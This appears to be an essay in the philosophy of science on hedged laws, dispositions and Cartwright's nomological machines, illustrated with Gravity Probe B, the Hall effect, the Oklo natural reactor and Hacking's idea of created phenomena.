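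It then matters whether *fundamental* dispositions, those with no underlying mechanism (electric charge may be one), can have finks or antidotes. Bird argues that they can't have finks, because a fink needs time to act. If a particle's fundamental disposition took a moment to produce its response, nothing inside the particle would change during that moment, so nothing could explain why the response came at the end of it and not halfway through. He concludes that the response must come immediately or, if time comes in discrete steps, at the next step, which leaves a fink no time to intervene. Muon decay gives some reason to doubt this argument. A muon has no known parts, yet it lasts about two microseconds on average before it decays. Its decay isn't a response to a stimulus, but it does come after a delay, and physicists know of no internal clock that times it.

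Antidotes are harder to exclude because they can be in place beforehand. Bird argues that writing them into the disposition doesn't work. On that revision, a poison is a substance disposed to kill anyone who has taken no antidote to any poison. But a man full of dimercaprol, an antidote to some other poisons, can still die of a cobra bite. The venom kills him because it is poisonous, yet the revised disposition can't explain his death because he has taken an antidote to some poison. Bird concludes more cautiously that antidotes are probably rarer at the fundamental level and may be eliminable there. In his 2007 book *Nature's Metaphysics*, he holds that fundamental dispositions yield strict laws and that only non-fundamental ones yield hedged laws. Corry, in *Can Dispositional Essences Ground the Laws of Nature?*, objects that this builds the strictness of fundamental laws into the theory,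 which therefore cannot accommodate Cartwright's claim that all laws are hedged.

Whether something interferes with a disposition depends on what counts as the disposition's response. Gravity is a very common antidote to charge if charge is a disposition to make other charges move, but it doesn't interfere with charge if charge is a disposition to exert a component force.

### What a capacity explains

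Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, removes the hedge in another way. He replaces "all As behave in this way if nothing interferes" with "all As are disposed to behave in this way", which has no exceptions because every A has the disposition, however it actually behaves. He and Bird differ partly over whether the law is the statement that things have the disposition, as Hüttemann holds, or the regularity that follows from a disposition, as Bird holds.

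Earman and Roberts had already raised a problem for any such view. A magnet's capacity to attract steel doesn't settle whether a nearby paper clip will move, since some other factor may outweigh it. So how can citing the capacity explain what the clip does? Hüttemann answers that physics has laws of composition, and he illustrates this with carbon monoxide. The molecule vibrates along its axis and also rotates. Physicists work out the energy of a pure vibrator and of a pure rotator, and quantum mechanics has a general rule for combining the two:

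H = H(rotation) + H(vibration)

where H is the operator that gives a system's possible energies. One step of vibration takes about 0.27 electronvolts and the first step of rotation about 0.0005, and a molecule that takes both steps gains roughly the sum.

Hüttemann goes too far when he says that the spectral lines of the separate parts can't be measured because only the energies of the whole molecule are observable. Astronomers map clouds of gas by a carbon monoxide line at 115 gigahertz, which comes from a change in rotation alone. But the line supports his main point, since it shows that the rotation's contribution survives in the whole molecule. This model treats rotation and vibration as independent, though in a real molecule they interact slightly because vibration changes the average distance between the atoms. Hüttemann allows for such cases with laws of interaction. In his second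 example, a crystal, physicists add terms for the forces between neighbouring ions to the terms for each ion on its own.

Capacities don't have to combine by addition. Cartwright points out that engineers use very different rules to calculate the current in a circuit from the capacities of its components. Two 100-ohm resistors give 200 ohms if connected end to end and 50 ohms if connected side by side, so the engineer also needs to know how they are connected.

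This answers Earman and Roberts wherever there is a rule of composition. Hüttemann concedes that there are probably no strict laws of composition outside fundamental physics, though he thinks local rules of thumb would be enough. For the patient on two drugs, there may not even be a rule of thumb. Her doctor could stop one drug, see her blood pressure rise by ten points, and conclude that the drug had been helping to lower it. But the doctor would have learned this from the patient herself, not by extrapolating from a trial in which people took the drug alone.

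If every law rests on dispositions, as Bird holds, then so does the rule of combination, or law of composition. A disposition can be present without showing itself, so a further law would have to settle what happens when something masks this disposition, and the same problem would arise for that law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the threat of an infinite regress. Bird's best answer is probably that nothing can mask a fundamental disposition, but he found this hard to establish. Hüttemann can stop the regress by treating the law of composition as an ordinary strict law. But then at least one law describes what actually happens, without exceptions, and someone who accepts one such law may wonder why there can't be more.

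### Hume's revenge

*All Else Being Equal* (Lipton 1999) defends dispositions and also gives the most damaging objection to them. Lipton first imagines that God completes a hedged law by listing all the circumstances in which nothing interferes, describing them only as observable or unobservable events, without mentioning forces or dispositions. The result would be true without exception, but Lipton thinks it usually wouldn't be a law, because whether anything interferes depends on accidents such as which way the wind is blowing. The disposition, by contrast, is stable and can be present even if the ideal circumstances never occur. For example, the sun attracts every planet, although none moves in a perfect ellipse.

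The objection, which he calls "Hume's revenge", is that a disposition needs a hedge too. To call a glass fragile is to say that it would break if someone dropped it, other things being equal. Nobody can list everything that would keep it from breaking, such as a thick carpet or someone catching it. If "other things being equal" had no clear meaning in the law, it has none in the disposition either.

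Schrenk's *Can Capacities Rescue Us from Ceteris Paribus Laws?* illustrates the same problem with Coulomb's law. Suppose that any two charges a distance r apart have the capacity to exert Coulomb's force on each other. To test this, a physicist has to know when the charges exercise that capacity. If they do so whenever they are a distance r apart, then they always exercise it, and the capacity claim is no improvement on the old law. Suppose instead that every charge has the capacity to exert the force on any other charge that comes within a distance r. This still doesn't accommodate Cartwright's 1992 claim that Coulomb's force is not the one that occurs if gravity also acts. A capacity that can go unexercised even when its condition is met needs a clause like "if nothing interferes", so the hedge is now in the capacity instead of the law.

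Cartwright's *Reply* argues that masses always attract each other, whether or not anything moves, so the capacity always operates and only the outcome varies. That seems right for gravity and charge. But if charges always exert Coulomb's force, then the law that they do is already true, and the capacity isn't needed to save it from exceptions. She would reply that "attract" is itself a capacity word, and perhaps it is, but most of her opponents already accept that word.

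Lipton's own reply to Hume's revenge is that people can refer to a disposition without being able to say when it shows itself. People referred to gold long before anyone knew what made it gold, because the word picked out a real kind of stuff through samples of it. He suggests that words for dispositions work similarly. This is plausible for charge but less so for "poisonous", because arsenic and cobra venom kill by different mechanisms and may have little else in common.

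Hüttemann replaces the condition "if nothing interferes" with "if nothing else is there at all". This avoids the triviality because it doesn't mention interference. Hüttemann claims success only for physics, where the condition works well enough for an electron or a planet. Most things that hedged laws describe need other things around them to behave as the laws say. For example, a drug needs a body to lower blood pressure, and a bird needs air to fly.

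Nobody can isolate a body completely, and Earman and Roberts object that if unknown capacities may always be at work, any course of events fits any set of capacities. Hüttemann compares Newton's first law, that a body keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed unless forces act on it, with an invented rival on which every body rotates unless forces act on it. A physicist can weaken the magnetic field around a charged body and watch its path become straighter, which supports Newton's law and not the rival. If she can't change the disturbing factor, she can sometimes calculate its influence, for instance by working out how a comet would move as the sun's mass shrank to zero. Both methods show what a capacity does as a known factor gets weaker. They don't rule out unknown factors, though a steady approach to a straight line is hard to explain if an unknown factor has much influence.

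Schrenk also objects that things can lose their capacities, which is a problem even without masking. An iron magnet loses its magnetism above about 770 °C, so "iron magnets attract steel" needs a condition even as a statement about what magnets can do. Cartwright accepts that a property may bring a capacity with it only in certain circumstances. She thinks the connections she has studied in physics are universal, while those in social science probably depend on institutions and politics. One of her examples of a capacity is that losing skills during unemployment tends to keep unemployment high. Physicists can measure the temperature at which iron stops being magnetic, but economists have no comparable list of the institutions under which lost skills would stop having this effect.

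## Nomological machines: how arrangement and shielding produce regular behaviour

Knowing that a thing has a capacity isn't enough to predict what it will do. Two electrons repel each other, for example, but repulsion can bring them closer together. Cartwright describes a case of this, which she owes to Towfic Shomar, in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of *The Dappled World*. One electron stays inside a cylinder while repulsion drives the other out through the open end. A magnetic field bends the second electron's path round into an insulated chamber attached to the cylinder. With the right dimensions, it ends up closer to the first electron than it started.

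Regular behaviour therefore needs more than capacities. Cartwright calls what produces it a nomological machine, which is a fixed enough arrangement of components with stable enough capacities that, in a stable enough environment, behaves regularly when it runs repeatedly. A law, in the sense of a regularity, holds only while such a machine is running properly. Pemberton and Cartwright (2014), in *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, conclude that the ceteris paribus clause limits such a law to cases where the machine is present and excludes factors that would disturb it. For example, aspirin cures headaches, other things being equal, but only if someone with a headache and a suitable body swallows it.

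### The sun and a planet

Cartwright's main natural example is the planetary system. In its simplest form the components are the sun and one planet, each with the capacity to attract the other. Kepler's first law says that the planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. To see what this requires, let r be the planet's distance from the sun, φ its angle around the sun, and u = 1/r. If the sun stays fixed and the only force F on the planet points along the line between them, Newton's laws of motion give

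F = −(l²u²/m)(d²u/dφ² + u)

where m is the planet's mass and l its angular momentum. (Because the force has no sideways part, l is constant, which gives Kepler's second law: the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.) An ellipse with the sun at one focus has the equation u = c(1 + e cos φ), where c and e are constants and e is less than 1. For this curve the second bracket equals c, so

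F = −(l²c/m)/r²

and the attraction must weaken with the square of the distance. Newton also proved that an attraction of this kind can produce an ellipse.

The sun's attraction doesn't always produce a repeated orbit, because the arrangement includes the planet's speed. Mars travels at about 24 kilometres a second. If it travelled at more than about 34, its orbit's eccentricity, e, would exceed 1 and Mars would leave the solar system on an open curve. The comet Borisov passed the sun on such a curve in 2019. The sun attracted it just as it attracts Mars, but the comet will not come back. A change in the capacities could also end an orbit. If the sun suddenly lost more than half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape. Under Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its orbit's long axis, but this holds only if the planet's mass is negligible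 beside the sun's. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, which makes its year about two days shorter than the law gives.

The solar system's shielding is natural and consists mostly of distance and empty space. Jupiter pulls on Mars thousands of times more weakly than the sun does, even when the two planets are closest. The stars of Alpha Centauri pull on Mars more than ten billion times more weakly than the sun does, and they accelerate Mars and the sun almost equally, so they barely affect how Mars moves relative to the sun. There is also hardly any gas to slow a planet down. But the shielding is imperfect, so real orbits depart slightly from Kepler's ellipses. Cartwright, in her *Introduction* to a discussion of the book, writes that imperfectly shielded machines produce "shaky regularities".

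An astronomer can either keep the simple machine and exclude the other planets with the ceteris paribus clause, or add them to the machine as components. Pemberton and Cartwright point out that the larger machine gives better predictions but recurs less often. This is the same difficulty Russell raised with the ticket machine.

In Cartwright's view, the odd motion of Uranus showed that astronomers had misdescribed the planetary machine's circumstances, and the discovery of Neptune corrected their description. She therefore denies that the discovery supports the idea that universal laws come first. But Earman and colleagues, who believe in universal laws, say much the same about the student who overlooked the charges on the two spheres. Le Verrier could work out where to look for Neptune only because he assumed that it would attract Uranus as other masses do. Cartwright grants in a footnote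 that people usually assume this because they suppose the capacity to attract is universal, though she thinks a weaker assumption would be enough.

### A battery

An ordinary battery is Cartwright's example of a machine that people build. In the Daniell cell, an early type, a piece of zinc stands in a solution of zinc sulphate, a piece of copper stands in a solution of copper sulphate, and a porous wall keeps the two solutions from mixing freely. Zinc gives up electrons more readily than copper does, but the electrons can reach the copper only through a wire outside the cell. The cell therefore produces a steady voltage of about 1.1 volts. If someone drops the zinc straight into the copper sulphate, the same reaction takes place, but copper coats the zinc, the liquid warms up, and no current flows through any wire. The components and their capacities are the same, and only the arrangement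 is wrong. Cartwright makes the same point about resistors and capacitors thrown together in a paper bag.

The other parts of the machine can fail too. The zinc eventually runs out. A spanner across the terminals diverts most of the current from the lamp, although the zinc gives up electrons as readily as before. It isn't always clear which part of the definition a failure belongs to. A crack in the porous wall, for example, damages a component, but it also weakens the shielding, because the wall protects the zinc from the copper solution.

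Regular behaviour requires repeated runs. A single planet or battery can run many times, but a seed germinates only once. Pemberton and Cartwright therefore count runs of the same kind of arrangement, so that many seeds can provide the repetition. They also describe how a failed machine can lead to a new one. Mould gets into a badly sealed dish of bacteria and ruins an experiment, but the bacteria near it die. A scientist then puts some of the mould into a clean dish to see whether this happens again, making the disturbing factor a component of a new machine.

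Cartwright predicts that a nomological machine lies behind every regularity that people rely on and think they understand. This prediction is hard to refute because she counts even a lever as a machine, with shielding too obvious to notice. Half of any large sample of carbon-14 decays in about 5,700 years, whether in wood or bone, hot or cold, with no arrangement or shield that an experimenter could point to. She might reply that each nucleus is a machine, since heat and chemical reactions carry too little energy to disturb it. But if a single nucleus counts, "machine" means little more than "thing that behaves regularly".

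### Gravity Probe B

Cartwright's most elaborate example is Gravity Probe B, a satellite that tested general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. She wrote about it before its launch in April 2004. According to *Finally, results from Gravity Probe B* (2011), the project took more than 47 years and 750 million dollars.

In Newton's theory, a perfect gyroscope keeps pointing in the same direction unless a torque (a twisting force) acts on it. The physicist Leonard Schiff calculated in 1960 that general relativity makes a gyroscope in orbit drift in two ways. The geodetic effect comes from the curvature of spacetime around the Earth, and frame-dragging comes from the Earth's rotation, which pulls spacetime round with it. In an orbit over the poles, the two drifts are at right angles, so one satellite can measure both. The predicted drifts were 6,606.1 milliarcseconds (thousandths of an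 arcsecond) a year for the geodetic effect and 39.2 for frame-dragging. The smaller drift is roughly the angle covered by the width of a hair seen from half a kilometre away.

*Gravity Probe B* (Everitt, DeBra and colleagues 2011) reports that the team set limits on 133 disturbing terms before the flight. The gyroscopes were four quartz spheres, each 38 millimetres across, which spun in a near-perfect vacuum inside a tank of liquid helium at 1.8 degrees above absolute zero. The team measured the gyroscopes' drift relative to the direction of a star, using a telescope pointed at it.

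The satellite combined several kinds of shielding, including barriers against magnetic fields. *The Gravity Probe B test of general relativity* (Everitt, Muhlfelder and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team cooled a folded lead bag until it became superconducting and then expanded it. The magnetic flux through a superconductor stays constant, so spreading it over a larger area weakens the field. Three bags, used one after another, reduced the field to about a five-millionth of the Earth's. Thin air and sunlight also pushed on the outside of the satellite, so thrusters countered these forces by steering it to follow one of the gyroscopes, which the forces couldn't reach. The satellite also rolled once every 77.5 seconds, so that torques fixed relative to its body would act in every direction in turn and mostly cancel out.

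A short calculation shows how much this helped. If a sphere's centre of mass is a distance δr from the point of support, any sideways acceleration f twists the sphere. To keep the resulting drift below Ω, the team needed

δr/r < 2vΩ/5f

where r is the sphere's radius and v the speed of its surface. With Ω at 0.1 milliarcseconds a year, the centre of mass of a sphere on the ground would have to be off by less than a ten-thousandth of a proton's width. In the steered satellite, an error of about 11 nanometres was acceptable, and polishers can achieve that. Cartwright claims that people often calculate how much shielding they need without using laws, just from what they know about shields and disturbances. This is probably true of someone sealing a jar of jam, but the Gravity Probe B team used mechanics.

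### Patches on the spheres

The spheres were so round that if one were as large as the Earth, its highest mountain would rise about 3 metres above its deepest valley. But the voltage varied from patch to patch on their surfaces and on the housings around them. The team had considered such patches before launch, but images of the surface had suggested they were a thousandth of a millimetre across or less, which would have made the torques negligible. Later measurements on a similar sphere found patches from a tenth of a millimetre to several centimetres across.

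The patches had three effects that nobody had foreseen. Each sphere wobbled slowly as it spun, and the team had expected the wobble to last for over a thousand years. Instead it settled down within months, which changed the calibration of the readings. The patches also produced a torque that grew with the angle between the gyroscope and the satellite's axis. In Science News' *Gravity Probe B finally pays off*, Everitt, the mission's leader, spoke of torques 100 times larger than expected, while the 2011 paper gives 200 to 500 times for this torque and the 2015 paper about 1,000. Finally, a gyroscope would sometimes jump by up to 100 milliarcseconds within a day or two, more than frame-dragging would move it in two years. This happened when a multiple of the wobble's frequency matched the satellite's roll frequency, because the roll then temporarily stopped cancelling the torques.

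After the main run, the team spent about six weeks pointing the satellite away from its star to measure the second effect. They calculated the jumps using another imperfection, a little magnetic flux that the shielding had left trapped in each sphere. The flux turned with the sphere and so revealed its exact orientation. Everitt and colleagues remark that the calculation would have been impossible without it.

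The final results, in milliarcseconds a year with errors of one standard deviation, were:

| | Geodetic effect | Frame-dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope 1 | 6,588.6 ± 31.7 | 41.3 ± 24.6 |
| Gyroscope 2 | 6,707.0 ± 64.1 | 16.1 ± 29.7 |
| Gyroscope 3 | 6,610.5 ± 43.2 | 25.0 ± 12.1 |
| Gyroscope 4 | 6,588.7 ± 33.2 | 49.3 ± 11.4 |
| All four | 6,601.8 ± 18.3 | 37.2 ± 7.2 |
| Prediction | 6,606.1 | 39.2 |

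Both combined results agree with general relativity, but the error for frame-dragging is 19 per cent of the measured value. The team had designed the mission for an error of about 0.5 milliarcseconds a year, but the actual error was 7.2, about fourteen times as large.

The analysis used 1,227 adjustable parameters for the four gyroscopes, which invites suspicion, but the team had some good answers. They derived the form of the torques from the physics of electric fields, and the jumps followed the spiral path that their derivation predicted. A second method, which didn't need a model of the misalignment torque, gave results in statistical agreement with the first. *The Generation of Knowledge through Experimentation in Fundamental Physics* (Evans 2016), a philosophy thesis on the mission, raises many worries about the analysis but concludes that the team's claims are valid.

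Satellites with much less shielding have also provided evidence of frame-dragging. According to *Was Einstein Right?* (2014), researchers tracked the orbits of the two LAGEOS satellites and reported confirming frame-dragging to within 5 to 10 per cent, though Everitt and colleagues put the accuracy at 10 to 30 per cent. The Earth's bulge at the equator disturbs these orbits far more than frame-dragging does, so the researchers had to calculate its effect and subtract it. Shielding makes a small effect easier to find, but researchers can sometimes do without it if they have a good enough theory of the disturbing factor.

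### Capacities or background regularities

In *Aristotelian natures and the modern experimental method*, another chapter of *The Dappled World*, Cartwright argues that experiments like Gravity Probe B make sense only if laws concern capacities. Strictly, the experiment tests a generalization about quartz gyroscopes of one particular construction, at one temperature, in space, but physicists treat it as evidence about how curved spacetime affects spinning bodies in general. She thinks they can do so because the experiment removes or corrects for everything else that could affect the gyroscopes. The curvature then acts according to its nature, and it has the same nature outside the experiment.

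Earman and colleagues reply that regularities can serve the same purpose as capacities. Physicists already know laws that connect torques with drift, and laws that connect charges, masses and friction with torques. They suppose that some law also connects curvature with drift. If they make all the known torques nearly zero, they can reasonably attribute any remaining drift to curvature and compare it with the prediction. This assumes that they haven't overlooked anything, but Cartwright has to assume that no unknown capacity is affecting the drift, which is no easier to check.

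She also argues that experimenters can't learn from regularities which factors to control. The general laws of electromagnetism don't include the magnetic properties of a particular material, while in detailed generalizations about particular devices the factors are too intertwined for experimenters to work out which will matter in a new design. Earman and colleagues agree that general laws aren't enough. But if the factors are hopelessly intertwined, someone who believes in capacities has the same problem. Separating the factors should be even harder for her, since she doubts that strict rules govern how they combine.

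The patches support this reply. Everyone already knew that charges exert forces, so a list of capacities would not have helped the team foresee the patches any more than a list of laws did. The team lacked a correct description of the surfaces. Once they had one, they could calculate the torques from the ordinary laws of electricity. Cartwright can still say that "torque", like "attract", is already a capacity word, but anyone who accepts component forces can make sense of the experiment without also accepting natures.

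### Ruphy's objection

Cartwright concludes from the rarity of nomological machines that the world is "dappled", with law-like order in some places and none in others. Stéphanie Ruphy objects in *Is the World Really “Dappled”?* (2003) that Cartwright's division between machines and messy systems is meaningless. She uses a thought experiment to argue that whether a system is a nomological machine depends on what one asks about it. If so, the division can't show that the world itself is dappled.

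The same arrangement can be a good nomological machine for one question and a poor one for another. We can treat the sun and planets as a machine to predict where Mars will be next year, but not where the Earth will be on its orbit in a little over 100 million years, because an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would by then make the prediction useless. Gravity Probe B is an even better example, because it used the same satellite and shielding to measure two effects. The geodetic drift was visible in the raw data from all four gyroscopes before anyone had modelled the patches, but frame-dragging was not.

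Ruphy is right that nothing is a nomological machine without qualification. Cartwright's definition partly reflects this by requiring an arrangement that is fixed "enough" and capacities that are stable "enough", since how much is enough depends on the purpose. But this doesn't make the division meaningless. Whether salt dissolves depends on the liquid someone puts it in, but it's a fact about the world that it dissolves in water and not in petrol. Similarly, once someone has chosen a question and a degree of accuracy, it's a fact about the world whether the system behaves regularly enough to answer it.

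The objection is stronger against Cartwright's claim that regularities are rare. To say how much of the world is orderly, she would need a way to count the questions that have regular answers, and people can ask any number of questions about the same system. Even if she considered only the motions of bodies, the result would depend on the accuracy she demanded. For example, nobody can predict to the centimetre where a leaf from an oak in a sheltered courtyard will land, but almost all of the oak's leaves land somewhere in the courtyard.

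## Phenomena that exist only in the laboratory

Some nomological machines seem to produce behaviour that had never occurred before people built them. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *The creation of phenomena* (1983), a chapter of his book *Representing and Intervening*, that this is common in physics. He thinks experimenters often create the phenomena that become central to a theory, although people usually suppose that scientists find phenomena in nature and then explain them. His best-known example is the Hall effect.

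### Hall's gold leaf

In 1879 Edwin Hall was a graduate student of the physicist Henry Rowland in Baltimore. He read in Maxwell's treatise on electricity that a magnet pushes on a wire carrying a current but not on the current itself. This seemed wrong to him, since a magnet generally has no effect on a wire without a current.

Hall reported in *On a New Action of the Magnet on Electric Currents* that he first reasoned a magnet would draw the current to one side of the wire and so increase the resistance. He put a flat spiral of wire between the poles of an electromagnet and measured its resistance with instruments that could detect a change of about one part in a million. The average measured change over thirteen series of readings was a decrease of one part in five million.

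Hall then realized that the magnet might press the current towards one side without moving it, which would create a voltage between the two edges of the conductor. Rowland had already looked for such a voltage in a metal plate and failed to find it. According to Leadstone's *The Discovery of the Hall Effect* (1979), the physicist Gustav Wiedemann had described a similar experiment as a demonstration that the effect didn't exist. On Rowland's advice, Hall replaced the plate with gold leaf mounted on glass. On 28 October his galvanometer showed a steady deflection, which reversed when he reversed the magnet.

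The modern explanation is short. Suppose a strip has width b and thickness t, and contains n mobile charges per unit volume, each of size e and drifting at speed v. A magnetic field B at right angles to the strip pushes each charge sideways with a force evB. Charges collect along one edge until the resulting voltage V pushes back equally hard, so eV/b = evB. The current is I = nevbt, and therefore

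V = IB/(net)

The Hall voltage is inversely proportional to the thickness of the conductor, which is why the gold leaf mattered. At the same current, leaf a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick gives 2,500 times the voltage of a plate a quarter of a millimetre thick. Even with the leaf, Hall had only about a tenth of a millivolt to detect. When he used a much thicker strip of copper instead, the galvanometer showed no lasting effect.

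Hacking doesn't claim that Hall created electricity or magnetism. Iseda's *Did Hacking Convert?* quotes a later remark in which Hacking says he thought of the photoelectric effect, "in a pure state", as created, but not electrons. The word "pure" is important because, as Hacking wrote in 1983, "In nature there is just complexity", which people analyse both by distinguishing laws in thought and by isolating phenomena in the laboratory. In a review, Hacking (1990) credits Maxwell with a similar idea, that an experimenter isolates the apparatus from "disturbing agents". On this view, charges and magnetic fields existed before 1879, but the Hall effect did not exist by itself anywhere.

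Hacking's (1991) *Speculation, Calculation and the Creation of Phenomena* makes the weaker claim that very few phenomena occur in nature in any readily discernible way. That is surely true, but an effect that nobody can discern may still exist. By the equation above, there was a sideways voltage in Rowland's metal plate too, but it was too small for him to be sure of. Fifteen years later he wrote that he had obtained the effect on a small scale. Hall himself wrote as if he had uncovered something. He said that the new electromotive force cannot show itself under ordinary conditions because the circuit in which it might act is incomplete, which is how one would describe a masked capacity.

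A Hall voltage also occurs in nature on a large scale. By day, about 100 kilometres above the magnetic equator, an eastward electric field crosses the Earth's horizontal magnetic field. Electrons drift upwards, but the air above and below this layer conducts poorly in the vertical direction, so charge builds up and creates a vertical voltage, much as it does across Hall's strip. The result is a strong current called the equatorial electrojet. Winds and changing sunlight disturb the effect far more than anything in a strip of gold leaf does, so Hacking could deny that it is pure. But then saying that Hall "created" the effect means only that he was the first to produce it without such disturbances.

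### How theory and apparatus come to fit

In 1992 Hacking made a bolder claim, that mature laboratory sciences vindicate themselves. He wanted to explain why their results are so stable when experimenters can alter almost every part of an experiment. His answer is that they keep altering the parts until they fit. Franklin (1993), in *Experimental Questions*, lists the elements that Hacking has in mind, which fall into three groups of five. Most of them are easy to find in Hall's work:

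| Group | Elements | Examples from Hall's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Questions, background knowledge, systematic theory, topical hypotheses, models of the apparatus | Does a magnet act on a current? Maxwell's theory; the guess that the current presses on one edge |
| Things | Target, source of modification, detectors, tools, data generators | Gold leaf carrying a current; electromagnet; galvanometer; glass plate and brass contacts |
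| Marks | Data, and their assessment, reduction, analysis and interpretation | Galvanometer readings; an 8 per cent spread; the conclusion that the effect is proportional to current times field |

A "topical hypothesis" connects a general theory with a particular experiment. Hall changed his topical hypothesis when the resistance test failed, then moved his detector to the edges of the conductor, and then changed the target from a plate to gold leaf.

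The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo's search for free quarks shows a complete cycle of adjustment, in which a change to the apparatus led to new data, a new model of the apparatus and a new interpretation of the readings. Quarks have charges of one third or two thirds of the electron's charge, so Morpurgo measured the charges on small objects between two electrified plates. At first he found a continuous range of charges, which fitted neither the existence of free quarks nor their absence. He tinkered with the apparatus and found only whole multiples of the electron's charge when the plates were farther apart. He then analysed the apparatus theoretically, decided that it was now working properly, and reported that he had found no fractional charges.

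Hacking thinks that once theory, instruments and data fit together, the theory is true of the phenomena that its instruments produce. Those phenomena may count as phenomena only because scientists can use the theory to interpret the data. He calls the result a "tailor-made fit". If he is right, laboratory success is weaker evidence about the rest of the world than it seems, because people have spent years producing the agreement between theory and phenomena.

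Franklin objects that Morpurgo had a better reason than theory to distrust his first results. Physicists had known since Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiments that fractional charges, if they exist, are very rare, so an instrument that couldn't detect whole charges wasn't measuring charge accurately. Franklin's objection seems right, although Hacking could answer that Millikan's result came from an earlier round of adjustment with a similar instrument.

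Cases where adjustment fails are harder for Hacking to explain. Albert Einstein and W. J. de Haas measured a ratio, g, between the magnetism of iron and the angular momentum of its electrons. As Hacking would expect, they stopped looking for errors when they got 1, the value their theory predicted. But other physicists repeated the measurement and settled on a value that disagreed with the theory.

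Rowland predicted, by analogy with the way magnetism rotates polarized light, that the Hall effect in iron would have the opposite sign to that in gold. Hall found that it did. But nickel, which is magnetic like iron, had the same sign as gold, and Hall could find no effect in glass, where Rowland's theory required one. These results did not fit, even though Rowland had every incentive to make them fit and an able experimenter working with him.

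Galison (1988), in *Philosophy in the Laboratory*, replies to an earlier version of Hacking's argument with a different explanation of stability. Theory, experiment and instruments have partly separate traditions, which don't all change at the same time. Hall, for example, published a measured value for silver in 1881, sixteen years before J. J. Thomson discovered the electron. The theory of what carries the current then changed completely, but Hall's figure, adjusted for units, was 8.6, close to Leadstone's modern figure of 8.4.

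### One resistance in different materials

The best evidence that laboratory phenomena aren't peculiar to the apparatus comes from a later version of Hall's experiment. In the ordinary effect, as the science writer Philip Schewe explains, the Hall voltage rises in a straight line with the magnetic field. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing studied electrons confined to a thin layer in a silicon transistor, at about 1.5 degrees above absolute zero and in a very strong field. The Hall resistance, which is the sideways voltage divided by the current, had flat steps at

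R = h/(ie²) ≈ 25,812.807/i ohms

where h is Planck's constant, e the electron's charge and i a whole number. The width of the sample and the number of electrons in it have dropped out of the formula.

In 1991 physicists at Britain's National Physical Laboratory compared the quantized Hall resistance of silicon with that of gallium arsenide, another semiconductor, and found no difference to within 3.5 parts in 10 billion. In 2011 an international team that included the same laboratory compared gallium arsenide with graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, and found no difference to within 0.87 parts in 10 billion. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures has also taken portable equipment to national laboratories in several countries, and their resistances agreed to within a few parts in a billion.

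The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* reports Hacking's argument that if quite different kinds of microscope show the same pattern of dots in a cell, it would be "a preposterous coincidence" for the dots to be an artefact. Woodward (1989) similarly distinguishes data, which depend on the peculiarities of a particular detector, from phenomena, which depend much less on any one device or procedure. A resistance that is the same in silicon and in graphene is a phenomenon in Woodward's sense, even if nobody ever finds it outside a laboratory.

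Physicists make some adjustments even here. Laboratories test their samples first and reject any with poor electrical contacts or steps that aren't flat. And since 2019 the international system of units has fixed h and e by definition, so a physicist who measured a different value of h/e² would almost certainly blame the device. But comparisons between materials don't depend on that definition, so they could have revealed a difference between graphene and gallium arsenide whatever the choice of units.

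### Reactors and masers that nobody built

In 1972 a French laboratory found that a sample of uranium contained 0.717 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, instead of the usual 0.720. The sample came from the Oklo mine in Gabon, where a natural nuclear reactor had used up the missing uranium-235 about two billion years ago. Uranium-235 decays faster than the more common isotope, so it then made up more than 3 per cent of natural uranium, roughly as much as in the fuel of many power stations. Groundwater slowed the neutrons enough to sustain the reaction. Xenon trapped in the minerals suggests that a reactor ran for about half an hour, until the water boiled off, and then stopped for two and a half hours while the rock cooled. The reaction was also naturally shielded from interference, because the ore contained little boron or other strong neutron absorbers.

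Masers are a similar case. A maser amplifies microwaves, which requires more molecules in a high-energy state than in a lower one. This never happens in a gas at equilibrium, and Charles Townes and his colleagues needed a specially designed apparatus to achieve it in 1954. In 1965, radio astronomers reported microwaves from clouds of gas in space that were far too intense to come from ordinary glowing gas. The clouds turned out to be natural masers, powered by nearby stars or collisions between molecules, and some of their radiation had been emitted thousands of years before the first laboratory maser.

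In *Leviathan and the Air Pump*, Martínez (2025) writes that for Hacking the laser doesn't exist until someone creates it in the laboratory, and describes the void in Robert Boyle's air pump in much the same way. But the space between the planets is emptier than anything Boyle could produce, and in 1981 astronomers reported that carbon dioxide high in the atmosphere of Mars amplifies infrared light as a laser does. The Martian gas has no mirrors to send the light back and forth, so it doesn't produce a laser beam, and perhaps no natural process does. To call an effect "created" is therefore to guess that it occurs nowhere else in the universe, and such guesses have been wrong several times.

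Cartwright could accept all of this, because her machines need the right parts and shielding but don't need a builder, and Oklo had the parts and the shielding. But Oklo is a serious problem for the idea that laboratory theories are true only of what laboratory instruments produce. In 1956 the chemist Paul Kuroda used the theory of man-made reactors to calculate that uranium deposits could have sustained chain reactions in the distant past, and nobody had adjusted the ore at Oklo to fit that theory.

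The rarity of an effect doesn't show that the laws behind it fail elsewhere. The equation for the Hall voltage implies that a thick copper plate will show almost no voltage, so the law predicts Rowland's failure to detect it. The physics of chain reactions likewise explains why they don't occur in uranium ore today. In these cases the phenomenon, rather than the law, is confined to special arrangements. A list of created phenomena can't establish whether the laws also hold in places too messy for anyone to calculate.

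### Taking the laboratory to the farm

Hacking also considers cases where laboratory science works in what he calls the "untamed world". He denies that the truth of the theory explains this success. The French sociologist Bruno Latour had already argued in *Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World* (1983) that laboratory science works outside because people first rebuild part of the laboratory there.

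Bruno Latour's example is Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine. In May 1881, on a farm at Pouilly-le-Fort, Pasteur's team vaccinated 24 sheep, left another 24 unvaccinated, and then injected them all with virulent anthrax. Two days later the unvaccinated sheep were dead or dying, and almost all the vaccinated ones were healthy. Latour stresses how much the farm had to change for this to work. Pasteur's assistants brought in disinfection, measured doses, fixed dates and written records. On his account, the vaccine could spread across France only if farms adopted enough of these practices.

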